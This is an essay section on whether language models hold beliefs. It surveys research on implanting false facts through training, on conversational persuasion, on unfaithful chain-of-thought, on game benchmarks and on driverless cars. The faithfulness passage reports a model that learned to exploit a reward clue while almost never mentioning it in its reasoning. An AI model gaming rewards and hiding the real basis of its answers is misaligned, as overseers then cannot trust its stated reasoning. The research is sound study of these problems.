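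Training on a document can therefore change what a model treats as true even if the document gives no good reason for the change. In this respect, training is more like repeated advertising than like weighing testimony. This is a problem for the idea that a model learns about the world from text the way people learn from witnesses, although a trained model may still weigh sources well when they are in its input.

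Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single small model to believe any claim that appeared between two markers in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims that were not in its training data, the rate of such responses rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. But these beliefs held up less well under push-back than beliefs implanted by training on a single claim.

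When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always said where the claim had come from, as a careful witness would, so its 9% doesn't mean that it usually rejected the claims. By this measure, the training made the model more of a believer partly by making it worse at acknowledging its sources. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean "behaves as if it believes". For Shanahan's question, the original model's behaviour might be the better response to evidence.

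### What conversation and reading can change

The implanted claims were about matters of fact. On moral and political questions, the answers of models from 2025 changed much more easily. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests. Another model then tried to change their minds over ten rounds of conversation. The researchers varied its method and recorded how often the first model's answer changed:

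| Method of persuasion | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7% | 27.2% |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| Support from prominent people | 64.4% | 15.1% |
| Social norms | 62.9% | 22.4% |
| Values | 60.8% | 22.8% |

We might expect a system that responds to reasons to change its mind much more often when it gets relevant information than when it hears that somebody prominent disagrees. For GPT-5, the difference was only about eight percentage points. But an appeal to values can be a good reason in a moral dilemma, and the figures don't separate changes for the better from changes for the worse. They show how easily the answers changed, but are only weak evidence that many of these changes had little to do with the quality of the reasons.

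Reading could have a similar effect without anyone trying to persuade the model. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions. Geng and colleagues also gave models tasks in which choosing a particular tool or action implied taking a side. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its actions less often than its stated views (40.6% compared with 54.7%), but Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often (40.0% compared with 24.9%). We will therefore sometimes attribute different beliefs to a model depending on whether we judge by what it says or what it does.

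### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Davidson asked what makes one of a person's several reasons the one she acted on. With a language model, researchers can change one consideration, run the model again and compare the result with the reasons in its written reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. They also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by choosing wrong answers that contained a clue. It learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most settings its reasoning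 mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old, and their hints were artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for the same problem without planted hints. Suppose we ask a model whether one river is longer than another, and then whether the second is longer than the first. If it answers yes both times and gives a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments probably isn't what led to the answer. Models that write out long reasoning did better than others, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

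A model can have a reason for its answer and fail to report it. If the professor's opinion changed the model's answer, the model responded to that opinion, and an expert's opinion is often a good reason to choose an answer. People can also be mistaken about what influenced them, and we don't conclude that they acted for no reason. But we usually learn people's reasons by asking them, and we can't rely on asking a system that leaves out most of the hints that changed its answers.

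*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that tested the written reasoning itself by cutting it short, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it. If the final answer stays the same when a crucial step is wrong, the model probably didn't need that step. How faithful the reasoning is seems to depend on the task as well as the model. In the coin experiments, the written count determined the answer, perhaps because the models could not count so many tosses reliably without writing. When a model can answer without writing anything down, its written argument may be more like a justification it adds afterwards.

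### Games without instructions

Most of these tests use familiar kinds of text, so a model may do well because its training data included something similar. This is less likely with ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of simple interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan. The score depends on how efficiently the player does this compared with people.

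When the games were released in March 2026, people could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz 2026). It reached 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

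The games are a good test of responsiveness because the evidence comes from the player's own actions. In a game it has never seen, a model has to press a button to learn that it turns a wall blue, because it can't have read this anywhere. It then has to notice what happened and revise its plan if the result isn't what it expected. Developers may have trained the newer models on similar games, which would make these more familiar, but a player would still need to discover the rules of each.

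Astra's two scores measure the whole system, not just the model, since the same model did much better with different software around it. Anyone who had concluded in March that such systems can't learn from unfamiliar surroundings would have been wrong within eight months.

A game on a grid isn't the world we share, as Shanahan might reply, but in these games something outside the system can show it to be wrong, which he found missing in simple chatbots. The same is true of a coding agent's work, because a program passes or fails its tests whatever the agent says about it.

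### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi has much tighter links to our shared world than a chatbot. It uses cameras, radar and lasers to track the cars and people around it, and adjusts its speed and direction as they move. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

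If a child runs into the road, that is a reason to brake, and a self-driving car brakes. It also satisfies much of Bennett's unity condition, because it avoids collisions in many ways, such as slowing, swerving and waiting, in response to many different signals. But it does very little that looks like giving reasons. For example, it doesn't argue with its passengers about the route or defend its decision to let a bus go first.

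In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. An ordinary driver would see that police officers were stopping the traffic, and would know that a gap beside the slow vehicles gave her no permission to pass. Her reason to stop depends on a practice, as a chess player's reason to move a knight does. We can't tell from the incident what the car detected, and people sometimes drive into closures too. But it shows how a system can respond very well to the positions of things and still miss what they mean to people.

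A chatbot is almost the opposite case, since it can explain clearly why drivers must stop for the highway patrol but has never had to stop for anyone. People who can state a reason can usually act on it too, so we seldom need to say which ability shows that someone has beliefs. We do need to say which for machines, because a machine may have one ability without the other.

### Whether models have stable dispositions

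Goldstein and Levinstein think it is easier to show that language models represent the world than that they have beliefs and desires. Most theories connect beliefs and desires with dispositions to act. On Robert Stalnaker's version, wanting something means being disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On such theories, a system could represent the world very accurately and still have no beliefs, if its representations did not guide it toward any goal.

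Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that producing only text is a serious reason to doubt that a chatbot has beliefs and desires, since a person who could act only by writing would still have them. Coding agents also do more than answer questions. They break a large job into parts, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Some write a plan and then follow it. An interpretationist can naturally explain this behavior by saying that the agent wants to satisfy the user and has beliefs about the state of the code.

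Goldstein and Levinstein list several complications, including that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions and that it has no lasting set of beliefs, because each session begins afresh. Raphaël Millière has also argued that training from human feedback produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, and no real deliberation about values. The first two complications are less serious, since employees also get many of their goals from other people, and some assistants can now keep memories between sessions. A mixture of conflicting tendencies is more troubling, because there may then be no single set of desires that makes sense of the behaviour.

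They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a slight change in wording makes a model act very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They offer two replies. One is that every conversation produces a new agent, so the agent that plays chess with you today wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote for you yesterday. The other is that one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour, and that models sometimes say things they don't believe.

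Treating each conversation as a new agent fits the long coding sessions well, but it doesn't help explain changes of mind during a conversation, like those Geng and colleagues found. The desire to please could explain these changes, but it could also explain almost anything else a model says, unless we specify what would count against it. For example, if GPT-5 agreed with its debate opponent only to please, it should return to its earlier view when it has to act and nobody cares which view it takes. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' plans are across different prompts, and consider the question open.

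### Beliefs, quasi-beliefs and acceptances

Chalmers's concept of a quasi-belief lets us describe models without settling this question. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system with the corresponding belief. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. For an interpretationist, quasi-beliefs may simply be beliefs. Block could accept that his look-up machine has quasi-beliefs and still deny that it thinks.

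The term "quasi-belief" is useful for predicting what a chatbot will do, but it doesn't solve the problem of unstable answers. If a model's answers about a moral dilemma fit one interpretation in one conversation and the opposite interpretation in another, the model as a whole has no definite quasi-belief about the dilemma, and at most there is a separate one within each conversation.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model isn't enough to find its beliefs, because a state can guide behaviour without being a belief. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, but not rely on his innocence when he asks her for a loan. Acceptances like this vary with what is at stake, whereas beliefs are more constant and respond to evidence. We need to watch a system in different situations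 to tell which it has.

The experiments on implanted facts support this argument. Slocum and colleagues trained standard probes to tell true statements from false ones and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes classified most of these claims as true, both in models trained on them and in models that only had them in the prompt. But the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, as one would expect if they had merely accepted it. The standard probes did not detect this difference between the prompted and trained models.

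Better methods for studying a model's inner activity may reveal more of these differences. Sutradhar and Roger used a technique that translates this activity into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These were common when the original model processed a false claim in its prompt, and much rarer after training. Friedman and Duede don't reject this kind of research, but they think researchers need to know what a system does before they can tell what its parts are for. Their example is a fish that senses its surroundings with an electric field. Scientists had tested it with signals that covered its whole body. When they later watched it hunt, they realised that prey produces much narrower signals, and they then found a mechanism that filters them.

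Friedman and Duede take a language model's surroundings to be mainly the conversation. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it keeps. This is a sensible programme for chatbots, but for an agent that maintains a website, we would also want to vary the website.

Shevlin considers the view that a chatbot only plays a character, which explains some strange behaviour well. When Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a small shop in its office, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We can treat this as a line from a play. But a human actor's real beliefs and intentions explain what the character says, so if nothing in the chatbot has beliefs or intentions, we need another explanation of why the character is so consistent. The people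 who wrote the training text may be part of it. Shevlin thinks this explanation becomes less convincing when a system takes in new information, pursues a goal and cooperates with other systems.

He therefore suggests that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires but perhaps few other mental states. Pain and emotion probably depend on how a system works inside, while we ascribe beliefs mostly based on lasting patterns of behaviour. He also proposes that we stop treating belief as all or nothing. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't work out what this would imply, such as who did it and why, so their state has only some features of belief. By comparison, the models in which Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims applied those claims to related questions rather well.

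Shevlin's scale has several dimensions, including how far a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other states in reasoning. For Shanahan, by contrast, a system that doesn't respond to evidence has no beliefs at all. A driverless car responds quickly to evidence about a narrow range of things. A language model can draw conclusions about almost any subject, but may revise them for poor reasons. Shevlin's account can describe both, but gives no rule for deciding which is closer to having beliefs.
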